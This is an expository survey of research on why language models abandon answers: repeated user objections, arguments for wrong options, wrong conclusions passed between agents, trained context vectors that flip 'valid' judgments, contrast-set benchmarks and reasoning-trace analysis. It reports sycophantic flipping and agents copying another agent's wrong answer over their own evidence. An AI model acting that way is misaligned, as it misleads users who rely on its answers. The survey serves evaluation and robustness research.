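A user may object more than once. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns without adding evidence. On a set of mathematics questions, "Think again" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 40.7 per cent to 30.1 per cent at its lowest point. When the researchers repeated the question instead, accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points.

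They describe the process as a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next answer being correct depends only on whether the current one is. If h is the harmful flip rate per turn and c the corrective flip rate, accuracy settles at

long-run accuracy = c / (h + c)

With h at 10 per cent and c at 5 per cent, a model's accuracy ends up at 33 per cent whether it starts at 90 or 10 per cent. This explains why repeated challenges slightly improved GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. It started at only about 10 per cent, and even random switching between options can raise a score that low.

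The formula assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to flip. But models flip less often on answers they are confident in, so accuracy may settle higher than the formula predicts from the first few turns. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o was already steadier than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

Users may also give reasons for disagreeing. In *Who Flips?* (June 2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had models write arguments of one, three, five or ten sentences for every wrong option on 2,052 exam questions. In a new session, the same model answered the question. If it was right, it then received the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", followed by the argument, and answered again. The models ran at temperature zero with reasoning turned off.

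The table gives harmful flip rates in per cent. The last column covers the same arguments with a note that the model itself had written them.

| Model | One sentence | Ten sentences | All lengths | All lengths, "written by you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3 | 45.8 | 39.3 | 54.3 |
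| GPT-5.1 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 20.3 |

Flip rates differ by 80 points across models, but lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten changes no model's rate by more than 10.5 points. Only the two smaller Qwen models flipped clearly more often after longer arguments.

The researchers aimed to test arguments without social pressure, but their introduction to each argument asserts that another option is correct. That assertion may cause many of the flips, which would explain why one sentence of argument flips almost as many answers as ten. The protocol has no control in which the model answers again without an argument, or reads the introduction followed by filler. The comparisons between argument lengths are sound, but the flip rates include an unknown number of flips that the argument did not cause.

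The content of the arguments has some effect. For each question, the researchers chose the ten-sentence argument, from any of the models, that had flipped the most models. With these arguments, the average flip rate rose from 50.2 to 61.5 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose by 23.6 points. This overstates how persuasive the arguments would be elsewhere, because the researchers selected and tested them on the same seven models. Without such selection, which model was challenged explained 77 per cent of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12 per cent.

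Flip rates also depended on the subject, ranging from 21 per cent in elementary mathematics to 81 per cent in moral disputes. It may be easier to argue plausibly for another option in a moral dispute than in arithmetic, where a wrong argument contains a mistake that a model can find.

A note attributing the argument to the model raised the average flip rate by 7.1 points, and Qwen3.5-4B's by 18.7. The note correctly stated that the model had produced this reasoning when asked the same question, but omitted that the researchers had told it to defend a wrong option. This implied that the model had once reached a different answer on its own, which would be a legitimate reason for doubt. Some of the increase may therefore be a sensible response to misleading information.

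### A wrong conclusion in another agent's message

Disagreement can also come from another model. In many automated systems, one agent (a model that carries out part of a larger task) drafts an answer and passes it to a second agent, which has its own evidence and gives the final answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the second agent's answers with and without the draft, with five models in that role and five benchmarks.

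The second agents answered 2,667 items correctly when they could not see the draft, counting each model and benchmark separately. When they could see it, they got 297 of those items (11.1 per cent) wrong. The highest rate was 32 per cent, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries. These figures include items on which the draft was correct, so the rate after a wrong draft is higher. Seeing the draft also led the second agents to answer many items correctly that they would otherwise have missed, and for agents with their own evidence the gains and losses were almost equal.

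In a control with the same number of attempts, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct database queries when it saw the draft and 2 when it did not, so a second attempt alone did not cause these errors. Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output, or removing its label, made no detectable difference.

Gong and colleagues tested the effect of the stated conclusion separately from that of the reasoning. They took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the rest of each draft still supported the correct answer. They showed both versions to the second agent, using only items it had already answered correctly from its own evidence. The table gives the number of items that the agent answered correctly with the original draft and wrongly with the edited one.

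| Second agent | LBMusique (questions needing several facts) | HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | BIRD (database queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

No item changed in the opposite direction. McNemar's test gives the probability of such a result if the edit made no difference. It ignores the items with the same outcome under both drafts, such as the 36 that GPT-4o mini answered correctly both times on LBMusique. Each remaining item is equally likely to favour either draft if the edit has no effect, like a coin toss. When all b of them favour the same draft, the two-sided probability is

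p = 2 × (1/2)^b

The p-value is about 0.0005 for GPT-4o mini's 12 changed answers and about 0.0002 for DeepSeek's 13. For Kimi's 3 it is 0.25, which is well within chance. But Kimi's result is weak evidence that the edit had no effect, because the test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. Six changes on 49 items is a flip rate of 12 per cent.

The test also compares a draft that has a wrong conclusion with one that has a correct conclusion, rather than with no draft. A correct draft may prevent errors that the second agent would sometimes make alone, and those errors then count as effects of the edit. A third run on the same items without a draft would have separated the two effects. Even so, for two of the three models, a bare conclusion evidently outweighed both the agent's own evidence and the reasoning in the draft on about a quarter of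 the LBMusique items.

### When pressure favours one answer

Adding a disagreement to the context may make a model more likely to give a particular answer, such as "no", regardless of the question. A flip after disagreement therefore does not prove that the model was responding to what the other party said.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* measures the effect of a user's disagreement by asking about the same story in two ways. Suppose a model has judged an action acceptable and the user objects. The model then answers "yes" to "Was the action wrong?" 30 per cent of the time and to "Was the action acceptable?" 50 per cent of the time. The flip rate is 30 per cent on the first question, where "yes" is the flip, and 50 per cent on the second, where "no" is the flip. If the model answered consistently, the two shares of "yes" would add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 80 per cent, and the 20-point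 shortfall is the model's bias towards "no". The first question therefore understates the average flip rate of 40 per cent by 10 points, half the bias, and the second overstates it by the same amount.

Disagreement increased the bias towards "no" in many cases. The largest shift on the moral stories was 26.4 points, for Sonnet 4.6 after the user claimed to be certain. With yes-or-no questions, the models' rankings under opinions and under challenges also looked more alike, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.34 on the version of each question where a flip means answering "yes", so some of the similarity came from the drift towards "no". This bias can't have affected the near-zero correlation in the main results, because there the models replied freely and ended with "wrong" or "acceptable".

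A bias of this kind can look like a precise effect on reasoning. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) asked models whether short logical arguments were valid. The added context was a sequence of numerical vectors that people cannot read, trained to change "valid" answers to "invalid". On types of argument absent from the training, it flipped 72 to 90 per cent of the "valid" answers that Qwen3.6-35B had initially got right, but changed at most 0.1 per cent of its correct "invalid" answers.

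The second figure is less impressive than it appears, because the vectors favoured the correct "invalid" answers. A model that answered "invalid" to everything would flip every targeted answer and spoil none of the others. Chen then replaced the vectors with a fixed bonus of 2 to the model's score for "invalid". This flipped 78.3 per cent of the targeted answers and damaged no others. On a second task, judging whether a set of statements could all be true together, the same bonus for "yes" flipped 75.0 per cent.

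Trained vectors are very different from a user's objection, so these rates don't measure how often people can persuade a model to abandon an answer. But the same problem arises in any two-option test where the pressure always favours the same answer. The test needs some items where the first option is correct and some where the second is, with pressure towards each option.

A model's preference for certain answers is less likely to explain the flips in the studies of arguments and messages. *Who Flips?* argues for every wrong option in turn, so a preference for one letter could not produce flip rates near 100 per cent. In the study of agents' messages, most answers are names, dates or phrases, and there is no reason for a model to favour the specific wrong answer in the draft. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a correct answer became wrong after a message. In 77 of them, the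 second agent gave the same wrong answer as the first.

A model could be copying the last answer it read without evaluating it. Copying cannot explain why Haiku 4.5 changed its answer after challenges that named no verdict, but it could explain many of the flips after an edited draft. Testing a message that mentions the wrong answer only to reject it would help distinguish copying from deference.

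## Small changes that should alter the answer

A low flip rate counts in a model's favour only if the model also changes its answer when it should. A model that ignored all new information would never flip, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model would look perfectly stable if it always wrote the same generic text.

Researchers test this with contrast pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one decisive detail and have different correct answers.

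### From edited film reviews to contrast sets

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One editor replaced "worst" with "wildest" and a rating of three stars with eight. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 per cent of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7 per cent of the edited ones. The accuracy of BERT, a larger language model, fell only from 87.4 to 82.2 per cent.

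Simpler classifiers trained on the same reviews had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. The editors had no reason to change such words, so the words stayed in the edited reviews, where they now appeared with the opposite sentiment. When the researchers trained the small network on both the original and edited reviews, it correctly classified 81.5 per cent of the originals and 92.0 per cent of the edited versions.

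*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made this a general method of evaluation. Experts altered test items from ten existing datasets by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed, and grouped each original with its altered versions. A model solves one of these contrast sets only if it answers every item in it correctly. On DROP, a set of reading questions that need some arithmetic, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the altered ones, and it solved 39.0 per cent of the sets. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that others in the group had altered. They scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the altered items than on the originals, so greater difficulty explains little of the models' losses.

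Contrast sets are nearly the opposite of a search like the one in *JevOut*, which looks for text that changes the model's answer but not the correct one. The experts write the changes without checking which ones a model gets wrong, which avoids a problem with such searches. But a contrast set can only reveal faults, not rule them out, because a model that handles the chosen changes may still fail on others.

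### How DecisionPivot checks its answers

DecisionPivot, the benchmark from October 2026, uses a program instead of the experts. Its core part has 7,800 items in 13 families. In one family, the question is whether a user may open a folder under nested permissions. In another, it is whether a log contains a claimed number of events, and in a third, whether a series of file operations reaches its goal. For each item, the program generates a case and calculates the answer. In most families, it then changes one decisive fact and nothing else.

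For every family, someone who had not read the program wrote a separate solver, and the two agreed on all 600 answers. This is a stronger check on the answers than the annotators' votes in *JevOut*, though it limits the benchmark to questions a program can answer.

The main measure is pair accuracy, which keeps its name even for groups of three or four items:

pair accuracy = groups with every answer correct / all groups

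One family of items shows why scoring by group is stricter than ordinary accuracy. Each item contains two versions of a contract and the facts of a case, and the question is whether the new wording changes the outcome. A reader who ignored the facts could get two-thirds of the items right but would solve only 1 of 201 groups.

Random guessing solves 16.1 per cent of groups on average, and 19 of the 40 decision models scored below that. A model that gives both members of a pair the same answer always fails the pair, whereas a random guesser sometimes gets both right. (A few models also lost points because some cases were too long for them.)

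### The right direction but the wrong answer

In the shipping-fee example, a fee of 24.03 kronor keeps the total just within the buyer's limit and a fee of 24.05 takes it just over. The table shows the probability that each of four models assigns to "yes, the item qualifies".

| Model | Fee 24.03 (correct answer: yes) | Fee 24.05 (correct answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 0.86 | 0.84 |
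| StartLux Instant 27B | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Clef 27B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.3, lowest reasoning effort | 1.00 | 0.00 |

GLM-5.3 is a general model that always reasons a little before answering. The other three are decision models that answer in a single pass, and each gave the same answer to both members of the pair. Perplexity Decider lowered its probability when the fee rose, but only by 0.16 in log-odds, and it would have needed a drop of more than 1.8 to change its answer.

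Zhuang and colleagues measured how common this is on 2,400 yes-or-no pairs. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave "yes" a higher probability on the member where "yes" is correct than on the other. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Model | Ranked correctly | Both answers correct | Both correct with the best single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux Instant 27B | 96.2 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
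| Perplexity Decider | 92.3 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Kev 27B | 84.0 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| Clef 27B | 78.6 | 25.0 | 30.6 |

Ranking is a lenient test, since guessing would rank half the pairs correctly. If Perplexity Decider guessed whenever the detail had no effect on it, a score of 92.3 per cent would mean that the detail had an effect in about 85 per cent of pairs, still well above 74.1 per cent. For Clef, the same calculation gives 57 per cent, compared with 25.0. These models often move in the right direction, but not far enough.

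Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" away from 0.5 barely narrows this gap, even when the researchers choose the cut-off with hindsight (last column), because a probability of 0.8 can go with a correct "yes" in one case and a wrong "yes" in another. If the gap came from a general leaning towards one answer, moving the cut-off would fix it.

The failures depend heavily on what the detail requires the model to do. Perplexity Decider solved 97.5 per cent of the groups that require applying a written policy, but 37.3 per cent of those that require checking a product against a list of requirements. Four single-pass models each solved at most 5 per cent of the pairs in which the total price was decisive, and none of those in which the current time determined a case's place in a queue. A model that gets the shipping-fee pair wrong may therefore have noticed the fee but been unable to add two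 prices exactly and compare the sum with a limit in one pass.

### Similar scores and extra reasoning

DecisionPivot also includes 35 public test sets, on which Perplexity Decider and another model, JEV-27B, have similar overall scores of 57.0 and 54.4. On the generated cases, their pair accuracy is 70.1 and 44.2 per cent. Pair scoring explains only part of that gap, because the models also differ when each generated item is counted separately (83.4 and 70.3 per cent). If a model's errors on the two members of a pair were independent, those rates would give pair accuracies of about 70 and 49 per cent, a wider gap than on single items. The public tests evidently don't capture a difference in how well the models handle cases that need exact rules and arithmetic.

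Reasoning helps on such cases. On a sample of 1,296 items, GLM-5.3's pair accuracy rose from 81.5 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort to 93.5 per cent at a high setting, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 121 to 265 tokens. The high setting also used a different temperature and allowed longer replies, so the extra effort may not explain the whole gain.

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model before and after reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter AutoThink model answers at once if it is at least 90 per cent confident and reasons otherwise. It reasoned on 61 per cent of DecisionPivot's core items, which raised its accuracy on those items from 57 to 93 per cent. Reasoning corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94.

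StartLux created both AutoThink and DecisionPivot, and AutoThink has the highest pair accuracy of the 40 decision models on DecisionPivot, at 86.9 per cent. The correct answers are calculated, which leaves little room for biased marking. But StartLux chose the kinds of task, and its training data include computer-generated examples, so its own models' scores need independent confirmation more than other models' scores do.

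### Old answers to changed questions

A model may miss a decisive change because the arithmetic is difficult, or because the question resembles a famous one so closely that the model gives the famous answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) presents 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Models that were almost perfect on the originals often repeated memorised solutions that no longer fitted.

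*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) uses a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the variant, staying is correct, but several models still recommended switching.

Models can also get a question wrong because it looks like a riddle. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine recent models answered 84.9 per cent of real riddles correctly, but only 50.7 per cent of questions that looked like riddles and contained no trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually treated these questions as straightforward, while each of the other eight treated more than a third of them as riddles.

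Models can also take an outdated answer from the conversation itself. *When Context Changes* (2026) tests models on records that later messages update, using a question that explicitly asks for the state after all updates. Models sometimes returned the old value. On one set of dialogues, a Qwen model did so 6.1 percentage points more often when an outdated mention was closer to the question.

### Which evidence is decisive

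Contrast pairs test whether a model responds to a decisive detail, but not whether it can tell which details are decisive. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test this by asking models whether a piece of evidence is decision-critical, meaning that some permitted change to it would alter the decision the rules require.

Suppose an application needs proof of both residency and employment. If the applicant has a job, the evidence of residency is critical, because misreading it would turn an approval into a refusal. It is not critical if the applicant has no job, because the application fails either way.

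A change to the evidence can have three outcomes:

- invariant: the condition keeps its status, for example because other evidence also supports it
- absorbed: the condition changes but the decision does not
- propagated: both change

The shipping-fee pair is a propagated change. The same listing has a 37-month warranty, and the buyer requires at least 36 months. If the warranty were 35 months, the item would fail regardless of the fee, so the change from 24.03 to 24.05 would be absorbed. Tests also need absorbed changes to detect a model that always treats the fee as decisive.

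The researchers' training method, INTERPACT, makes a model work through these steps. It calculates the chance that an edit changes the decision by adding up, over every other status the condition could take:

P(condition has that status after the edit) × P(decision differs, given that status)

If an edit has a 0.8 probability of making an applicant fail the residency requirement, and that failure has a 0.95 probability of changing the decision, the edit has a 0.76 probability of changing the decision through residency. For an applicant without a job, failing residency might have only a 0.05 probability of changing the decision, which would lower the overall probability to 0.04.

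Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B 207 original cases, each with one piece of evidence marked, and asked whether changing that evidence could change the decision. The model answered 60.1 per cent correctly before training and 68.3 per cent after it. Answering "no" every time would have scored 58.9 per cent, because the evidence was not critical in 122 cases. The untrained model still had some ability, since its accuracy averaged 58.7 per cent when the critical and non-critical groups were given equal weight, compared with 50 for a constant answer. Training raised that average to 66.6 per cent.

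In a related test, the trained system compared two versions of a case that differed only by a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition. It also wrongly predicted a new decision 6.3 percentage points more often than the strongest rival method did. All these results come from one small model, and larger ones may do better.

### Warranted and unwarranted change

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, counts both missed and unwarranted changes after adding or removing a premise in short logic problems. Among answers that were correct at first, Dhanda defines

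- inertia = P(answer stays the same | it should change)
- over-flip = P(answer changes | it should stay the same)

Qwen3-4B had an over-flip rate of zero and an inertia rate of 60 per cent, compared with 10 and 20 per cent for Phi-4-mini. A test that used only irrelevant premises would have ranked Qwen3-4B first. The samples are tiny, though. Qwen3-4B initially answered 13 of 20 problems correctly, so its inertia rate is based on at most ten answers.

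The smaller Qwen3-1.7B always answered correctly when a new premise supported the conclusion, but never when a supporting premise was removed or a new fact defeated the conclusion.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that making models resist pressure from users can make them worse at accepting justified corrections. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) plots how often a model gives in to wrong suggestions against how often it accepts right ones, which separates the two behaviors.

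The four possible outcomes fit in a table. Suppose two models each answer 200 yes-or-no questions correctly. An experimenter then edits every question, changing the correct answer to 100 of them and leaving it the same for the other 100.

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| It should change (100 questions) | Model A: 60, Model B: 10 | Model A: 40, Model B: 90 |
| It should stay the same (100 questions) | Model A: 10, Model B: 60 | Model A: 90, Model B: 40 |

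Both models changed 70 of their 200 answers, a flip rate of 35 per cent. But model A is right on 150 of the edited questions and model B on only 50, fewer than B would get right by never changing an answer. Subtracting the rate of unwarranted changes from the rate of warranted ones gives A a score of 50 points and B a score of −50. A model that never changes its answer scores zero, as does one that always changes it. The score for corrections and abandoned correct answers when a user disagrees works the same way.

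Most of the experiments on added text measure only the bottom row, and two models can match there but differ widely in the top one. In DecisionPivot, adding irrelevant text changed 6.6 per cent of the answers of Kev 27B and 6.7 per cent of those of Clef flash, a smaller model. Yet Kev solved 44.2 per cent of the contrast groups and Clef flash 12.5 per cent. (The first comparison used an earlier version of the items.)

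## Where in the written reasoning the answer changes

A reasoning model may write thousands of words, called a reasoning trace, between reading a question and answering it. Comparing final answers shows that an addition changed the result, but not where in the trace the change happened. Researchers have two main ways to track an answer through the trace. They can stop the model partway and force it to answer, or they can let it finish many times from the same point and count how often it reaches each answer.

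### Forcing an early answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the factorial 5! to illustrate the first method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. They cut off the model's reasoning after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5", before it has multiplied anything, and ask for the final answer. If this answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the model may not have needed the rest of the reasoning.

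In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a finished reasoning trace after each sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and record what the model writes next. This gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

A series such as C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D contains three switches, but the move to B is a brief reversal, which Datta and colleagues define as a change that reverts within three sentences. To find lasting changes, they also smooth the series by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B.

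| Task | Traces with a lasting change (%) | Switches per trace | Lasting switches per trace | Brief reversals per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0 | 3.59 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 76.5 | 7.15 | 1.64 | 3.40 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

On the first two tasks, the models in the study briefly reversed their answers about three times per trace on average, and up to 5.8 times in mathematics. An experimenter who forces an answer at only one point can therefore record a flip that the model undoes a sentence later.

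The paper's main finding is that the answer changes on only 32 per cent of questions. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because tool choices almost never change and mathematics answers usually do. Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. This figure seems to cover only traces in which the answer changed, so only about 12 tool-choice traces contribute to it.

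Much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict when the answer had settled. Stopping at that point cut reasoning tokens by 38 per cent on multiple-choice questions and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. But answering with no reasoning at all lowered it by 14.6 points on those questions and by 60.3 points in mathematics. The method also records only the top answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. The reasoning may have raised that answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.99, for example.

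*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that when Qwen 2.5-3B solved school arithmetic problems, only 3.5 per cent of the answers it eventually got right were already available after the first step. This seems to contradict the title of the other paper, largely because the tasks differ. A model can often pick the right tool or option at once, but it usually has to work through a calculation before it can give a number.

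### Letting the model finish many times

A forced answer can be wrong simply because the model is halfway through a calculation that it would have completed correctly. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, avoid this by letting the model continue. They define the potential of a partial trace as

potential(t) = P(final answer is correct | the question and the first t tokens of the trace)

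The potential at a point in the trace is estimated as the share of correct answers when the model finishes the trace 128 times from that point. This takes far more compute than forcing one answer and is still noisy. At a potential of 50 per cent, the standard error is 4.4 points, so two neighbouring estimates can differ by about 12 points by chance.

They applied the measure to competition mathematics problems that each model solved only some of the time, and analysed the traces that ended correctly. The potential rose steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of these traces, depending on the model, and dropped sharply in 5 to 41 per cent. These figures cover only drops from which the model recovered, so they exclude the traces most relevant to harmful flips, in which it did not.

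In one trace on a geometry problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B applied the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The inequality is valid but too weak to give the minimum the problem asks for, and the potential fell sharply. The potential rose again when the model wrote that two sides could be equal. The sentences that made a wrong answer more likely contained no false statement, so searching a trace for its first error can miss them.

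The size of a change may also be a poor guide to how hard a person would find the step. In another trace, the potential rose little while a Qwen2.5 model set up and solved the equations for a walker's speed. Most of the rise came later, when the model substituted the speed into an equation it already had. In other cases, the potential stayed near zero until the last lines, where the model guessed correctly.

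The potential is the average outcome over everything the model might write next, so on average it stays the same as the model writes. But each trace must end at 1 or 0, so one that starts at 0.7 and ends with a wrong answer must lose 0.7 along the way. It is therefore more useful to measure whether the loss is spread out or concentrated in a few sentences than to note that it occurred.

### Irrelevant context and shorter reasoning

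The studies described so far follow traces with nothing added to the question. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) compares traces for the same problem in different contexts. The problem comes after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in a conversation, or in the same message as another problem. The table gives the results with Shakespeare on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

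| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy, with Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

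Across these five models, two benchmarks and three kinds of context, reasoning became shorter in 29 of 30 comparisons. Shorter reasoning did not always mean worse answers. Gemini had the largest reduction, 74 per cent, on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond after an unrelated problem, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When Shakespeare's text came before the same questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66 per cent fewer reasoning tokens and its accuracy fell by 20.7 percentage points. In a separate test with 50 runs per problem, accuracy fell mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty.

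When Rodionov and colleagues read traces from Qwen3-32B, they found no sign that the Shakespeare passage confused the model, which briefly called it irrelevant and moved on. The model's checking changed most. On a set of easier mathematics problems, it used 12.4 per cent fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36.1 per cent fewer after that point.

The model's checks could have been shorter because of what it had already written, so the researchers held the earlier reasoning fixed. They took traces written with irrelevant context, deleted the last 64 tokens of reasoning, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare before the problem. The reasoning ended within those 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases with no Shakespeare and in 46 per cent with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "Wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11 per cent and 5 per cent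 of cases respectively.

This is close to a matched control, because only the context differs. However, the cutting point somewhat favours the result, because each trace ended 64 tokens later when the model first wrote it with irrelevant context. A related test also used traces written without irrelevant context. The researchers asked the model how confident it was in its partial solution, and it gave the highest rating to 62.0 per cent of these traces when the context contained no Shakespeare and to 90.4 per cent when it contained 16,000 tokens of it.

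If the model's errors came only from stopping too soon, making it continue should correct them. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished reasoning traces on the olympiad problems, either keeping or removing the Shakespeare text.

| Model | With Shakespeare (%) | Told to check, Shakespeare kept (%) | Told to check, Shakespeare removed (%) | Problem alone (%) |
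|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

Gemma recovered most of its loss once the passage was removed, which suggests the passage was still interfering with its checks. Qwen3.5 recovered little either way, so much of its loss may already have been in the written reasoning. One point is only four problems here, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

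Accuracy can fall even when the reasoning keeps its length. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on examples with irrelevant context, after which its reasoning was almost as long with Shakespeare in the context as without it. Adding Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. More reasoning effort reduced the instability caused by meaningless text, but the length of a reasoning trace evidently does not measure how well the model uses it.

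### Earlier wrong attempts

Many systems show a model its previous attempt and ask for a better one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that attempt is wrong. They gave 11 models one or two incorrect solutions, written by the model itself or by others, and told them to verify each before solving the problem again. They used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table gives accuracy on 653 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

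| Model | No draft (%) | One wrong draft (%) | Two wrong drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

These losses are larger than the 10 to 20 per cent that the paper gives as its overall range. GPT-5, tested only on four small sets of competition problems, lost at most 6.3 points with one wrong draft and gained slightly on one set. (Two Gemini models have identical scores in all three conditions on another set, probably because of a copying error.)

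Accuracy still fell on most benchmarks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, so overlooked mistakes do not fully explain the drop. Cheng and colleagues also examined only the replies in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. In those replies, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but gpt-oss-20b remained much less accurate than with no draft.

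To see whether the drafts influenced the form of the new solutions, the researchers drew each Game of 24 answer as a tree, with numbers at the ends and operations at the branching points. They then counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to it than answers written from scratch, which suggests that the models reused parts of the draft. But answers written after a draft are also wrong more often, and two wrong answers may resemble each other more than a right and a wrong one, which could explain some of the similarity. Comparing each wrong answer with a draft the model had not seen would show how much of the similarity arises simply because both answers are wrong.

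The extra text could also have shortened the models' reasoning, as the Shakespeare text did. An unrelated solved problem of the same length would control for this. Results for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond allow a rough comparison. An unrelated problem earlier in the conversation lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points in *Reasoning Shift*, while a wrong draft lowered it by 22.5 points on the harder subset in *Contextual Drag*. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from the draft's content.

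In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong answers without worked solutions. On 43 spatial problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39 per cent when the user suggested the wrong answer, and by 37 per cent when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply. They report similar losses in programming, but those tests used problems that each model had failed at first, so they do not measure harmful flips.

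Repetition strengthened the effect. Three small open models lost 10 to 42 per cent of their accuracy after one planted reply and 24 to 62 per cent after five. Accuracy before the planted replies was only weakly related to accuracy afterwards, although in *JevOut* the uncertain answers flipped most easily. Several repetitions may be enough to flip the more certain answers too.

The errors also mostly matched the planted answer. After ten planted replies, that answer accounted for 75 to 99 per cent of the errors seven small open models made on GPQA-Diamond. Each question has three wrong options, so a model that ignored the planted answer would choose it in about a third of its errors. Nam and colleagues had picked the planted answer at random from the wrong options, so it was not necessarily a mistake the model tended to make. The models may have copied it without any change in how they reasoned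 about the problem.

### Copying the answer at the end of a trace

Copying can be especially misleading when researchers edit a trace to find out which steps matter. The usual method is to introduce errors at different points and see where accuracy falls most. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If an error changes that number, the model may answer incorrectly because it copied the number, regardless of the earlier reasoning.

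Garcia tested this with a matched comparison. Qwen 2.5-3B read solutions to school arithmetic problems, some with errors in the final third, and then gave its own answer. Errors in the final third reduced accuracy from 97 to 21 per cent, a loss of 76 points. Garcia then removed only the sentence stating the answer and kept all the reasoning. The same kind of errors now reduced accuracy from 96 to 92 per cent, a loss of 4 points. (The paper prints the first pair of accuracies for 100 problems but describes the comparison as covering 300.)

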